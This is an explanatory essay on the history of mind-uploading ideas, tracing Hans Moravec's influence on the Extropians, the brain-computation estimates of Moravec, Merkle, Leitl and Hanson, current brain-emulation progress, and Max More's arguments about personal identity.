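# Mind uploading and Hans Moravec's influence on Extropian thought

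## Who were the Extropians, and what did they take from Hans Moravec?

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer, where it would continue as a running program. Nobody has done this, but in the late 1980s and the 1990s a small, largely Californian group called the Extropians treated it as something they might live to use. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted technology to take human beings past their biological limits. They named themselves after "extropy", which they used as the opposite of entropy. Their founder, Max More, defined it in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) as a measure of intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth, among other things. Most Extropians also wanted very little government, or none. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought "libertarian transhumanism" was a fair label for this combination of views in *The Extropian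 Creed* (2000).

The Extropians took much of their picture of uploading from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and above all from his book *Mind Children* (1988). It is harder to say exactly how much, because the group had other sources and some members had thought about uploading before they read him.

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation that freezes people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile of the group for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that More then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. The two published the first issue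 of their magazine, *Extropy*, in August or September 1988 and printed 50 copies. O'Connor began signing himself Max More in the sixth issue.

An email list followed in 1991, and the magazine announced the launch of the Extropy Institute in its ninth issue, in 1992. The Institute held its first conference in 1994. It was still small when McClellan visited in early 1995, with about 360 paid-up members and about 500 people reading the email list, and it worked out of an upstairs office in More's apartment. The magazine had a larger audience. Goertzel estimated that it had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

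### Moravec and *Mind Children*

In his job, Moravec worked on much humbler problems than transferring minds. He told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism*, that he had spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 he had one that made it across three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. In 1980 he helped set up Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Four years later he replaced expensive video cameras with ten-dollar sonar range finders, had the robot map the space around it, and was surprised to find that it could navigate reliably.

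In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that machines would match human intelligence within about fifty years and then surpass it, because each generation of machines would design a more intelligent one. These "mind children" would inherit human culture without human genes. They might replace people, or people might join them. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) first rejected two partial measures. Genetic engineers could breed better humans, but these would still think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Surgeons could move a brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would remain fixed and limited. The remaining option was to move the mind out of the brain, which Moravec imagined a robot surgeon doing layer by layer while the patient stayed awake. Afterwards the person could think a thousand times faster, keep back-up copies, travel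 between planets as a laser signal and swap memories with other people.

Moravec addressed this argument to readers who already hoped for very long lives. "Long life loses much of its point", he wrote, if we spend it gaping at machines that have to explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. This would understandably have concerned cryonicists, who had arranged to be frozen so that they could see the future. Moravec, a roboticist, was warning them that they would not understand it in their present form.

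Readers elsewhere were divided. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec trained, read the manuscript for Harvard University Press at the end of 1986. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he advised the press to publish because the book had a great many ideas, and readers would find some convincing and others not. He thought the projections of computer power dull, "though not inaccurate". He complained more sharply that many of the ideas for building tiny computers involved wishful thinking and that Moravec did not admit this often enough. He also suggested that Moravec say more in the chapter called "What am I?". The charge of wishful thinking carries some weight because McCarthy was about as friendly a reader as the book could have had.

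In "No Loyalty to DNA" (*The New Yorker*, 1989), Brad Leithauser called Moravec's book "tonic", partly because its early chapters give a sober account of how hard it is to make a robot see and move. After that, he felt, even the wilder predictions had to be treated with respect. But he objected that Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as labels for a robot's success and danger signals, then drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots and people felt the same things. Moravec also takes for granted that a mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate. Leithauser allowed that most experts would probably agree, but he thought it unwise to pass over the question, because if Moravec is wrong about it, most of the later predictions are unachievable.

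Other critics objected to the future Moravec described. The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed the book under the title *Matter Over Mind* in The New York Review of Books (1990) and, by Platt's count, twice used the word "horrific" of Moravec's ideas. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, told people the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, however, praised Moravec for going beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists. By 1992, publishers had brought out German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese translations of the book.

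### Moravec in the magazine, at the conference and on the list

Harvard published *Mind Children* in October 1988, a month or two after the first issue of *Extropy*, so Moravec's book cannot have prompted More and Morrow to start the magazine. It reached them soon afterward, however. Reboil's online index of *Extropy* lists a review of the book by Max T. O'Connor in the second issue.

Moravec first wrote for *Extropy* in July 1992. His six-page article in issue 9, *Time Travel and Computing* (1992), considered what a computer could do with a component whose output arrives before its input. The article on uploading in that issue, "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness", was by David Justin Ross. Moravec's second article, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), appeared in issue 10 and discussed how humanlike minds would fare among leaner artificial ones. Twenty years later, More reprinted it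 in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology he edited with Natasha Vita-More.

Moravec wrote only two articles in the magazine's seventeen issues. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote mostly on nanotechnology, had six, and Nick Szabo had four. The magazine's later articles on uploading were by the cryptographer and nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in issue 11, and the economist Robin Hanson, in issues 13 and 14. If Moravec shaped what Extropians thought about uploading, he did it mainly through the book.

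The Institute nonetheless chose Moravec as keynote speaker for its first conference, held in Sunnyvale, California, in the spring of 1994, according to its *Conferences & Summits* page. The page lists Marvin Minsky as keynote speaker in 1995, Eric Drexler in 1997 and Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Moravec's paper, *The Age of Robots* (1994), takes up seventeen pages of the proceedings, which More edited.

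Moravec's text, dated June 1993, is mostly a timetable for four generations of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040, with the mental powers first of reptiles, then of mammals, primates and finally humans. In the one sentence of the abstract that bears directly on uploading, Moravec wrote that once robots reason as people do, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". In *After Life* he had stressed the difference between being replaced by machines and becoming one, and had offered mind transfer to readers who objected to being replaced. Here he treats the two as alternative descriptions of one outcome, though readers with cryonics contracts might have been expected to care which was true.

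In his *Extropian Principles reading list*, sent to the email list in October 1997, More (1997) put *Mind Children* among ten books that would give a newcomer much of the Extropian outlook, though he warned that a place on the list did not mean full agreement. He listed it under "Important Technologies", beside Drexler's books on nanotechnology and a handbook from Alcor. The philosophy section held two books by Paul Churchland, a materialist philosopher of mind, along with works by David Gauthier, J. L. Mackie and W. W. Bartley, but nothing by Moravec. This suggests that More valued Moravec as a guide to what engineers might one day manage, and went elsewhere for his philosophy. It also suggests that Extropians could look to Churchland for the case for a material mind, which Leithauser had found missing in Moravec.

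Ordinary members left fewer records. The fullest is a July 1999 post by Jim Fehlinger, *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)*. He recalled that Moravec had "dared to suggest seriously" that a runaway growth of machine intelligence, which Fehlinger knew from Vinge's fiction, might come within his own lifetime. He remembered most the gradual transfer of a mind to a machine, which he liked because it made no duplicate and did not interrupt the person's consciousness. Fehlinger had read Moravec's book before he came across the Extropians online in 1997. For him, at least, Moravec was part of the preparation for joining the group, where he then found company. This is one person's account, written about a decade after the book came out, but nobody had prompted him to make a case for Moravec.

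Others on the list followed Moravec's work without being in awe of it. In April 1997 a member forwarded *Moravec's Mind Age*, Tom Easton's (1997) review of a manuscript that the publisher Bantam had cancelled. Moravec's next book, *Robot*, appeared the following year. In *Moravec's "Robot"*, Greg Burch (1998), a director of the Institute, told the list that the book was an update of *Mind Children* with more detail on the four generations of robots. He recommended it as a history of the field and an account of its current state, but he had misgivings about the speculative last third and thought the novelist Greg Egan handled the same ideas more entertainingly.

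By then Extropians commonly discussed much of what Moravec had imagined. A member who went by Jay Prime Positive told McClellan in 1995 that after uploading he expected to spend most of his time in "dataspace", with several bodies and several copies of himself. Max More told McClellan that uploading was not about getting rid of the body, since people would want new bodies and would just want their brains replaced "with something more effective". Moravec had offered his imagined patients copies of themselves and a new body of their choice, and had called the brain's limited intelligence our biggest handicap. Neither man mentioned Moravec to McClellan, and by 1995 they could have picked up these ideas from one another, from Hanson's articles or from novels.

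### Other sources of the idea

Very little of this was new in 1988, even from Moravec. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) had already described the robot surgeon, the dial for speeding up one's thoughts, the back-up copies and the merging of memories, and had predicted that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe". Some of its sentences recur nearly word for word in *After Life*. The ideas had been in print for ten years before there were any Extropians, and a keen reader of science fiction could have met something like them without opening *Mind Children*. The book added a full-length argument, supported by estimates of computing power, and the backing of a university press.

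Cryonics was a separate source, and for several members an earlier one. McClellan noted that many members had come to the group through cryonics. People who plan to be revived have a practical reason to ask whether the person who wakes will be the one who was frozen. Cryonicists were debating identity and duplicate persons in 1987, and O'Connor wrote an essay on the question that year, before he could have read *Mind Children*.

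The group also had other heroes. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986, described machines that build things molecule by molecule, which would provide tools small enough to scan brains or revive frozen patients. The book was on More's list of ten, and the second issue of *Extropy* carried nanotechnology news as well as the review of Moravec. The group took from Vinge the expectation that once machines were cleverer than people, progress would become too fast for people to follow. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, gave members a way to describe themselves as "transhumans", people on the way to becoming something else. *Extropy* reviewed his *Are You a Transhuman?* in its fourth issue, and he spoke at the Institute's second conference.

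Goertzel called Moravec "an Extropian stalwart and hero", but observed in the same essay that Moravec and More did not entirely agree. He attributed this partly to their different interests, since Moravec's was robots and More's was extending life. A roboticist could see uploading as an option for people who did not want to be left behind, and be content with the future whether or not anyone uploaded. More, who had signed up for cryonics while still a student, wanted to live to see that future himself.

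## How was a brain to be moved into a computer, and how much computing would it take?

In *After Life*, Moravec describes the reader lying on an operating table, fully awake, with only the skull numbed. A computer beside the table is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program yet.

The robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the surface of the brain. Microscopic instruments cover the hand, and a cable connects it to the computer. Magnetic resonance measurements map the chemistry of the first few millimetres of tissue in three dimensions, while tiny antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models the top layer. The computer runs this program on the same inputs the real tissue receives. The surgeon compares the program's outputs with the tissue's and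 adjusts the program until they almost match.

The patient then gets a button that, while pressed, makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the nearby neurons and feed them the program's output instead of the tissue's. The patient tries it a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer of tissue still receives and reacts to signals, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it away, lowers the hand a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the hand rests deep in the brainstem. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes and opens their eyes in a new body.

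Moravec said that less gradual methods were conceivable, so he presumably chose this one to reassure nervous readers. The surgeon tests each replacement piece before destroying the original tissue. The patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought, so it is hard to identify a moment of death. Extropians argued at length about whether this means the patient has survived.

However, the button shows only that a program gives the right outputs for whatever the patient happens to see and think during those few minutes. The program could still be wrong next month, when the real tissue would have rewired itself in learning something. Different programs can also match the same set of signals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, say that recordings of neural activity are often not enough to determine a model's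 settings. They want experimenters to switch neurons on and off as well and observe the effects.

Moravec also gave the surgeon's hand a very difficult job. Neuroscientists today record activity in living brains and map the wiring in dead ones, which they fix chemically and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. The hand has to record activity and map wiring at the same time, in living tissue, without disturbing the layers underneath. Moravec gave only half a sentence to his largest assumption, that the surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture".

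### The retina estimate

Moravec took more trouble over the computer. To find out how powerful it would have to be, he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job programmers already knew how to do, and settled on the retina. Researchers in computer vision had spent twenty years writing programs to detect spots, lines and motion in television pictures, and the retina does much the same with the image that falls on it. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, each of which reports about ten results a second. A program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. So the retina does the work of

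1,000,000 fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or about what the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, could manage.

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He picked a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10¹³ (ten trillion) instructions per second. Scaling by neuron count alone would have given 10¹², and by volume alone 10¹⁴.

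This estimate covers the computing needed to do the brain's job with well-written programs. Imitating the brain's neurons one by one could take far more. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain is about as easy to replace with efficient code as the retina, and nobody had written the code that would settle this.

To forecast when computers would be powerful enough, Moravec plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. Supercomputers needed to improve on the Cray 2 by a factor of 10,000, which he thought would take "a little over twenty years", though at the rate he found it would take nearly 27. Desktop computers needed to improve a millionfold, which would take forty years, until around 2029.

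### The Extropians' own figures

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Ralph Merkle (1989) repeated Moravec's retina calculation with somewhat different numbers. He assumed that each fibre reported 100 times a second and that the brain was between 100 and 10,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He noted that this result agreed with Moravec's, and thanked Moravec for comments and help.

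Merkle's article for the eleventh issue of *Extropy*, "Uploading Consciousness" (1993), which More and Vita-More reprinted as "Uploading", proposed uploading people after legal death rather than while they were awake. The only known ways of getting a sufficiently detailed description of a brain involved taking it apart, and Merkle observed that most people usually object to this, as do the courts. The structure that holds long-term memory should still be there after legal death, and readers who died before uploading was possible could have themselves frozen. This suited cryonicists much better than Moravec's operation, which requires a working brain.

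Merkle then asked how much memory the computer would need. Recording the position and type of every atom in a brain would take about 10²⁸ bits. But a chemist can describe a whole protein molecule almost as briefly as a single atom, and anyone interested in behaviour can skip the molecules and describe the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. With 10¹⁵ synapses at roughly 100 bits each, that takes 10¹⁷ bits. The lowest estimate came from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments on how much people retain of texts, pictures and music. Landauer found that they remember about two bits per second whatever the material, which adds up to little more than 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle settled on 10¹⁸ bits, enough to cover every neuron, synapse and nerve impulse, and offered a "High Fidelity system" that tracked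 each atom for anyone who thought this was too little.

Merkle estimated the brain's computing speed in three ways. The estimate based on the retina gave the same 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second as before. Counting synapses gave a higher figure of 10¹⁶, based on 10¹⁵ synapses each handling about ten impulses a second. The third method divided the power available to the brain for computing, about 10 watts, by the energy an impulse uses in travelling one millimetre, which Merkle took to be roughly the distance between synapses. In 1989 he calculated that energy from the electrical charge stored on the nerve's membrane and got a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 1993 he calculated it from the current flowing through the membrane's sodium channels, and the ceiling fell to about 3 × 10¹². His two results from the third method differed by a factor of more than 600, which gives a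 fair idea of how uncertain all these estimates were.

Merkle concluded that the true figure was probably towards the low end of the range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶, but adopted the high end to be safe. The figure he adopted is a thousand times Moravec's, though his best guess was not far from Moravec's. He expected a computer of this capacity to fit in a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century.

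Eugene Leitl was much less cheerful. In January 1997, playing devil's advocate on a mailing list, Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, set out this multiplication:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses per neuron × 100 operations per synapse per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds per second = 10²⁰ operations per second.

Leitl and Merkle agreed on the number of synapses, but Merkle counted one operation each time an impulse arrived, about ten times a second. Leitl wanted the computer to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not anything had happened there, and allowed 100 ordinary instructions for each update. Those two choices account for the whole ten-thousandfold difference between their estimates.

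Leitl also calculated that, with the hardware of the day, simulating one human in real time would take a trillion PCs, because each could fetch only about 10⁸ words from memory per second. A single PC would need 32,000 years to simulate one second. Storing the brain's 10¹⁷ bits would take 50 tons of the best laboratory memory chips, drawing 100 megawatts. Many Extropians expected nanotechnology to remove such obstacles, but Leitl thought it uncertain at best that it would arrive in time, since nobody had proved it physically feasible, and he hinted at cryonics as a fallback.

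Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that an upload would need 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, and used these figures to work out how small its body could be. He did not derive either figure. On those assumptions, and with the molecular computers Drexler had described, a humanlike body 7 millimetres tall could carry its own brain and think about 260 times faster than an ordinary person. It would use 16 watts and glow. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec gave a similar figure for storage. He thought that a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits.

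| Author | Operations per second | Bits of memory | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ | under 10¹⁵ | vision programs that do the retina's job, scaled up 10,000 times |
| Hanson | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | assumption |
| Merkle, in More and Vita-More | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | one operation per impulse at each synapse |
| Leitl | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 100 operations per synapse every millisecond |

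The ten-millionfold disagreement between Moravec's and Leitl's figures mattered less than its size suggests to people who trusted Moravec's price curve. If computing gets a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, using Leitl's figure instead of Moravec's delays uploading by about 47 years. A delay that long could determine whether someone lived to see uploading, unless they had a cryonics contract. Marvin Minsky made light of the delay in a 1995 talk to Extropians, which More and Vita-More also reprinted. He said Moravec's view was that uploading was technically possible in 30 or 40 years, and "maybe it's 200, who cares, with cryonics it might not matter".

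### Moving a mind without understanding it

Hanson's main contribution to the method was to argue that Moravec's surgeon could get by with much less knowledge. Programmers can move, or "port", an old program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it was written in and can make each instruction do the same thing on the new machine. Hanson proposed treating a brain the same way. Neuroscientists would learn how small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells change state in response to their neighbours. Technicians would then take a brain apart, record the type, state and connections of every unit, and build the same network in a computer. If the model of each unit was good enough, the whole should behave as the original brain did, even though nobody could explain how it thought.

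Hanson therefore thought uploads might well arrive before anyone worked out how to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. He expected that early models that got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would an upload with no connection to the outside world.

Hanson did not mention, though, that the less one understands the brain, the bigger the computer has to be. Moravec's figure of 10¹³ was for running programs that somebody understood well enough to write efficiently. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it can't take these shortcuts and has to allow computing power for every unit, as Merkle and Leitl did.

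Hanson argued that a model of a brain could be good enough without being exact, because small disturbances don't throw a brain off course. Merkle had made a similar argument in *Extropy*. He conceded that any model will eventually drift away from the original, but brains already tolerate cosmic rays, last night's dinner and the death of tens of thousands of neurons, so errors smaller than the effect of a beer should hardly matter. This is a sensible answer to worries about random noise, but a weaker one to the worry that the model leaves something out altogether, because such an error can push the model in the same direction all the time.

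The second worry has turned out to be the serious one. A programmer porting software can look up what each instruction does, but there is no such reference for neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the rules by which synapses change. The closest thing to a test of Hanson's idea is a 2024 simulation of a fruit fly's brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). They took the brain's wiring diagram, gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of all connections with a single adjustable number. Even this crude model produced some simple behaviours. But a wiring diagram gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, and leaves out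 their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. Mineault also notes that wiring drives much of what a fly does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex, so success with flies may not carry over to people.

### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec was right about how fast hardware would improve. By 2025, well within his forty years, a single graphics processor could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times his figure for a human brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues give 10¹⁴ as the requirement for simulating a mouse brain, which Moravec had thought the largest supercomputers of the 1980s could match, and they add that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations more than raw speed does. Brain scanning is much further behind. In a 1989 report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle predicted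 that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away". Nearly four decades later, the largest complete map covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone*, say that mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons is not yet possible. The largest piece of human tissue mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Nobody has recorded every impulse across a whole brain in any animal, which Moravec's surgeon would have to do layer by layer in a conscious person. Running a mapped brain is also at an early stage. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model from the San Francisco company Eon Systems that walks and grooms in a simulated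 body but cannot form a memory, and Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". Stanford researchers plan a "digital twin" of the human brain, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they would train it on data that scientists plan to spend five years collecting, rather than copy one person's brain connection by connection.

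## Would the upload be the same person?

Some people who accepted that Moravec's operation could work still thought it would kill the patient. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) reports their view that whoever wakes in the new body is "a self-deluded imposter". Moravec called the assumption behind this objection body identity, the idea that a person is the stuff of one particular body and survives only if that stuff continues. His own position, pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and he dismissed the rest as "mere jelly". On this view, the patient survives the operation if the process is preserved.

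Moravec illustrated the difference between body identity and pattern identity with the matter transmitter from science fiction. The machine scans a traveller atom by atom, taking the body apart as it goes, and sends the description to a receiver that builds a duplicate from local atoms. A believer in body identity has to conclude that the machine kills the traveller. A believer in pattern identity holds that the same person arrives at the receiver, and that if two receivers pick up the signal, both of the people who step out are the traveller. Moravec compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it.

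Moravec accepted that two running copies of a person would each keep changing and so become two people. In his view, if someone destroys one as soon as the copy is made, nobody is lost, but if both live separately for a year first, the killer is "the murderer of a unique human being". He therefore thought a recent backup would save most of a person, and he attributed any remaining terror of death to instincts left over from having only one copy.

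If a pattern that changes for long enough becomes a different person, the same should happen to anyone who reaches sixty, even without copying. Moravec gave no rule for telling whether a process has continued or become someone else. He thought that line was as hard to draw as the point at which a fetus becomes a person. Max More spent much longer on this problem.

### More's first answer

More's early essay on the question, "Identity Under Duplication", appeared in the July 1987 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics*, before *Mind Children* was published. It mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, *Star Trek* and the film *The Fly*, but not Moravec. More wrote it for cryonicists who feared that their duplicate would be someone else, and by September Alcor had received several letters about it.

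He distinguished four kinds of continuity. Material continuity exists where the same atoms or molecules remain. Structural continuity requires only that the arrangement lasts, as when a neuron keeps its place and connections while its atoms are replaced. Functional continuity requires only that the replacement does the same job, as a new vacuum cleaner of a different design does. Causal continuity exists where the earlier thing explains the later one and the two share some structure or function, even if a gap in space separates them.

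More then argued in small steps, starting from the fact that our brains exchange their atoms all the time. Material continuity therefore cannot be what makes us the same person over time. A surgeon who replaced one neuron with an equivalent would extend that natural process slightly. Replacing the whole visual system with a machine would extend it a little further, and the patient would still have the same memories, character and values. More next imagined the parts of the brain vanishing one after another, each replaced by an equivalent, until nothing original was left. After that, he saw no reason to fear a transporter that takes a traveller apart and reassembles the same atoms elsewhere, or one that uses new atoms. In the last case, a body is damaged beyond repair and technicians wake a copy stored two weeks earlier. More thought this no worse than a knock on the head that erases two weeks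 of memory.

He challenged anyone who disliked the conclusion to name the step at which they would stop. Few people could, but this does not settle the matter, because two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them. Max More later accepted this point. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), part of his doctoral dissertation, he distinguished becoming a changed person from being replaced by a new one, and said that some cases in between could count as either.

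Copying also raises a problem of logic. If A is identical to both B and C, then B must be identical to C. But if Max splits in two, the resulting people can sit in different rooms thinking different thoughts, so they are not identical to each other and cannot both be identical to Max. More's solution was that Max survives without being identical to either of them. Each is a "continuer" of Max, a term More took from Nozick, and having a continuer is enough to survive. More thought the word "identity" no longer fit such cases, but he saw this as a fact about language and no reason to think that anyone had died.

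Max More made this point most strongly in the case of Max1 and Max2. Max1 makes a copy of himself, Max2, who wakes at once and lives a normal life. Later Max1 learns that he is about to be destroyed. More thought Max1 should be annoyed at losing everything he had done since the copying, but should not regard his destruction as the end of his existence, because Max2 will go on.

This argument has a gap because, by More's own definition, Max2 continues the man who made the copy but not the man Max1 has since become. Neither branch of a split person continues the other. More could answer that Max1 should identify with the man he was at the copying and treat the loss of everything since as amnesia. That is believable if the two have lived apart for two weeks, but More set no limit on the time, and Moravec would have called killing Max1 after a year murder.

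### What has to cause the later person?

In 1987, More imagined that someone disintegrates you and, seconds later, a freak quantum event produces an exact double. He left open whether the double would be you, but answered the question in his dissertation, *The Diachronic Self* (More 1995). The dissertation built on the work of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who denied that a person is anything more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events.

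Parfit described two relations between the earlier and later stages of a life. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. It is strong when the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl she was at eight, but each day of her life connects strongly with the next. Continuity therefore lets someone change almost completely and still be the same person, a possibility Moravec's definition did not account for.

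Parfit added that continuity must have the right kind of cause. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), which he put online nineteen years after finishing the dissertation, More compared four views of what that cause might be:

- On the narrow view, it has to be the normal one, the continued existence of the brain.
- On the wide view, any reliable process will do.
- On More's own view, which he called the conservative interpretation of the widest view, the cause can be indirect and unreliable, but the earlier person must help to explain both why the later one exists and why the two are alike.
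- On the extreme view, the later person only has to be similar enough, whether or not the earlier one had anything to do with it.

He tested these views on several cases. In one, surgeons move a sick man's brain into a cloned body. In another, a transporter scans and atomises a traveller in Los Angeles and builds a duplicate from new atoms in Tokyo. In a third, set in 2330, a society devoted to reviving the dead reconstructs Francis Bacon from traces of the past, using a new physics that lets it work out every earlier state of the universe. In a further case, the physicist Frank Tipler imagined beings in the far future creating every possible person, one of whom would match Bacon exactly.

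| View | Brain transplant | Transporter | Bacon reconstructed from traces | Bacon among all possible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | survives | dies | dies | dies |
| Wide | survives | survives | dies | dies |
| More's | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| Extreme | survives | survives | survives | survives |

An upload is in much the same position as the traveller in Tokyo, except that the receiver runs a program instead of building a body. Only the narrow view rules out the upload being the same person, and Max More thought that view parochial. Glasses were once an abnormal cause of good eyesight. If artificial brain parts became common, the narrow view would seem to imply that they had started to preserve people whom they would previously have killed.

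More's main argument against the narrow view used Parfit's story of a surgeon who replaces a brain with exact replicas of its parts. In one version, the surgeon removes and replaces a hundredth of the brain at a time. In the other, she removes everything before putting any replicas in. The patient is unconscious throughout and ends up with the same new parts either way, so More could not see how the order of the work could determine whether the patient survived. He then supposed that the procedure was unreliable because the surgeon might have a heart attack halfway through, and argued that if she finishes, the patient is no less alive because of the risk. This is a good argument against anyone who, like Fehlinger on the Extropians' list, trusts a gradual transfer more than a sudden one, but it does little to persuade someone who distrusts both.

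More's view would allow some odd cases of survival. For people who disliked surgery, Moravec had suggested a computer worn like a pair of glasses. It would study its owner for years, learn to imitate them and take over their life when they died. More would not object to such a roundabout cause, but he would have to ask whether the machine had acquired its owner's character or only their way of talking.

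Max More insisted, however, on some causal link. The philosophers Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin had imagined discovering that a hidden process produces each moment of our lives and that no moment affects the next. They thought we would go on believing in persons. More replied that we would have discovered that there were no persons, because an intention formed now could make no difference to what anyone did later, and new evidence could never change a conclusion. On his view, then, neither the quantum double nor Tipler's Bacon is the original person.

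### How much can a person change?

Many Extropians hoped for more than survival as they were, and expected to improve themselves beyond recognition. Parfit's theory seemed to give them a reason to care less about the people they would become, since connectedness falls as a person changes. More thought this a mistake, and used three possible futures to show why. In each of them you keep half of your present characteristics:

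- You lose the other half and gain nothing.
- You lose the other half and gain about as many new characteristics.
- You lose the other half but gain so much that what you kept is a tiny fraction of the whole.

Connectedness with the present is 50% in all three futures. Yet More argued that practically everyone would prefer the second to the first, and most would prefer the third to the second. Our concern for the future therefore can't simply follow the degree of connectedness. The chapter cites *Mind Children* in a footnote here. If Moravec was right that minds in computers would run thousands or millions of times faster, a person could reach the third future within a single year. More used Moravec here for an example, and took the theory of identity from Parfit and Nozick.

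In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self* (2014), More gave three reasons for caring about a distant future self more than connectedness alone would justify. You may value your life as a whole, the later self may be closer to your ideal, or you may have made self-transformation one of your goals. He also argued that some connections matter more than others. If he woke with all of Winston Churchill's memories but was still timid and bored by politics, he would not be Churchill. If he lost his own memories but kept his values, projects and temperament, he would still be Max More. Values are desires that many of our other desires support, or that we hold as commitments, and projects organise them over years. On this account, an upload with perfect recall but altered values would be a worse continuation of the person than one with amnesia but the same values.

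More also wrote in the fourth chapter that a drastic and sudden improvement could end a person just as a massive stroke could, because connectedness depends on the extent of a change and not its direction. He thought most people could still become their ideal selves without dying, because they would choose ideals that fitted their present values. But an upload who enhanced every trait at once, right after uploading, would risk not surviving as the same person.

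More applied the same theory to death. *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), the second chapter of More's dissertation, argued that a person is dead only when no possible technology could recover the information needed to restore them. Someone whose heart has stopped, or whom Alcor has frozen in good condition, is "deanimate", meaning neither alive nor dead. So is someone who exists only as a stored brain scan, whom More called "inactivate" and compared to a patient in a coma. Moravec had written in 1986 that you are not dead until the last copy is erased, but More credited the informational view of identity to Merkle and the cryonicist Mike Perry, and said most cryonicists who had expressed an opinion seemed to share it.

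### Objections

If the scan does no harm, the patient can get up from the table and watch the upload leave in its new body. If the surgeon then offers to dispose of the old body, the patient will refuse, even though the upload exists. But the upload is exactly what it would have been if the scan had destroyed the brain. If the upload is somebody else when the patient survives, it is hard to see why it would be the patient when the brain is destroyed.

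Moravec answered that the original and the copy are both the patient at the moment of copying and become different people afterwards. Max More discussed a similar case of Nozick's, in which surgeons transplant half of a dying man's brain into a new body while the old body lingers for an hour or two weeks. If the old body had died at once, the man would have lived on in the new one. Nozick thought it unfair that a person should be "doomed by an echo of his former self". More agreed that a theory of identity could allow a short overlap, but thought several years would be too long. He was more cautious here than in his discussion of Max1 and Max2.

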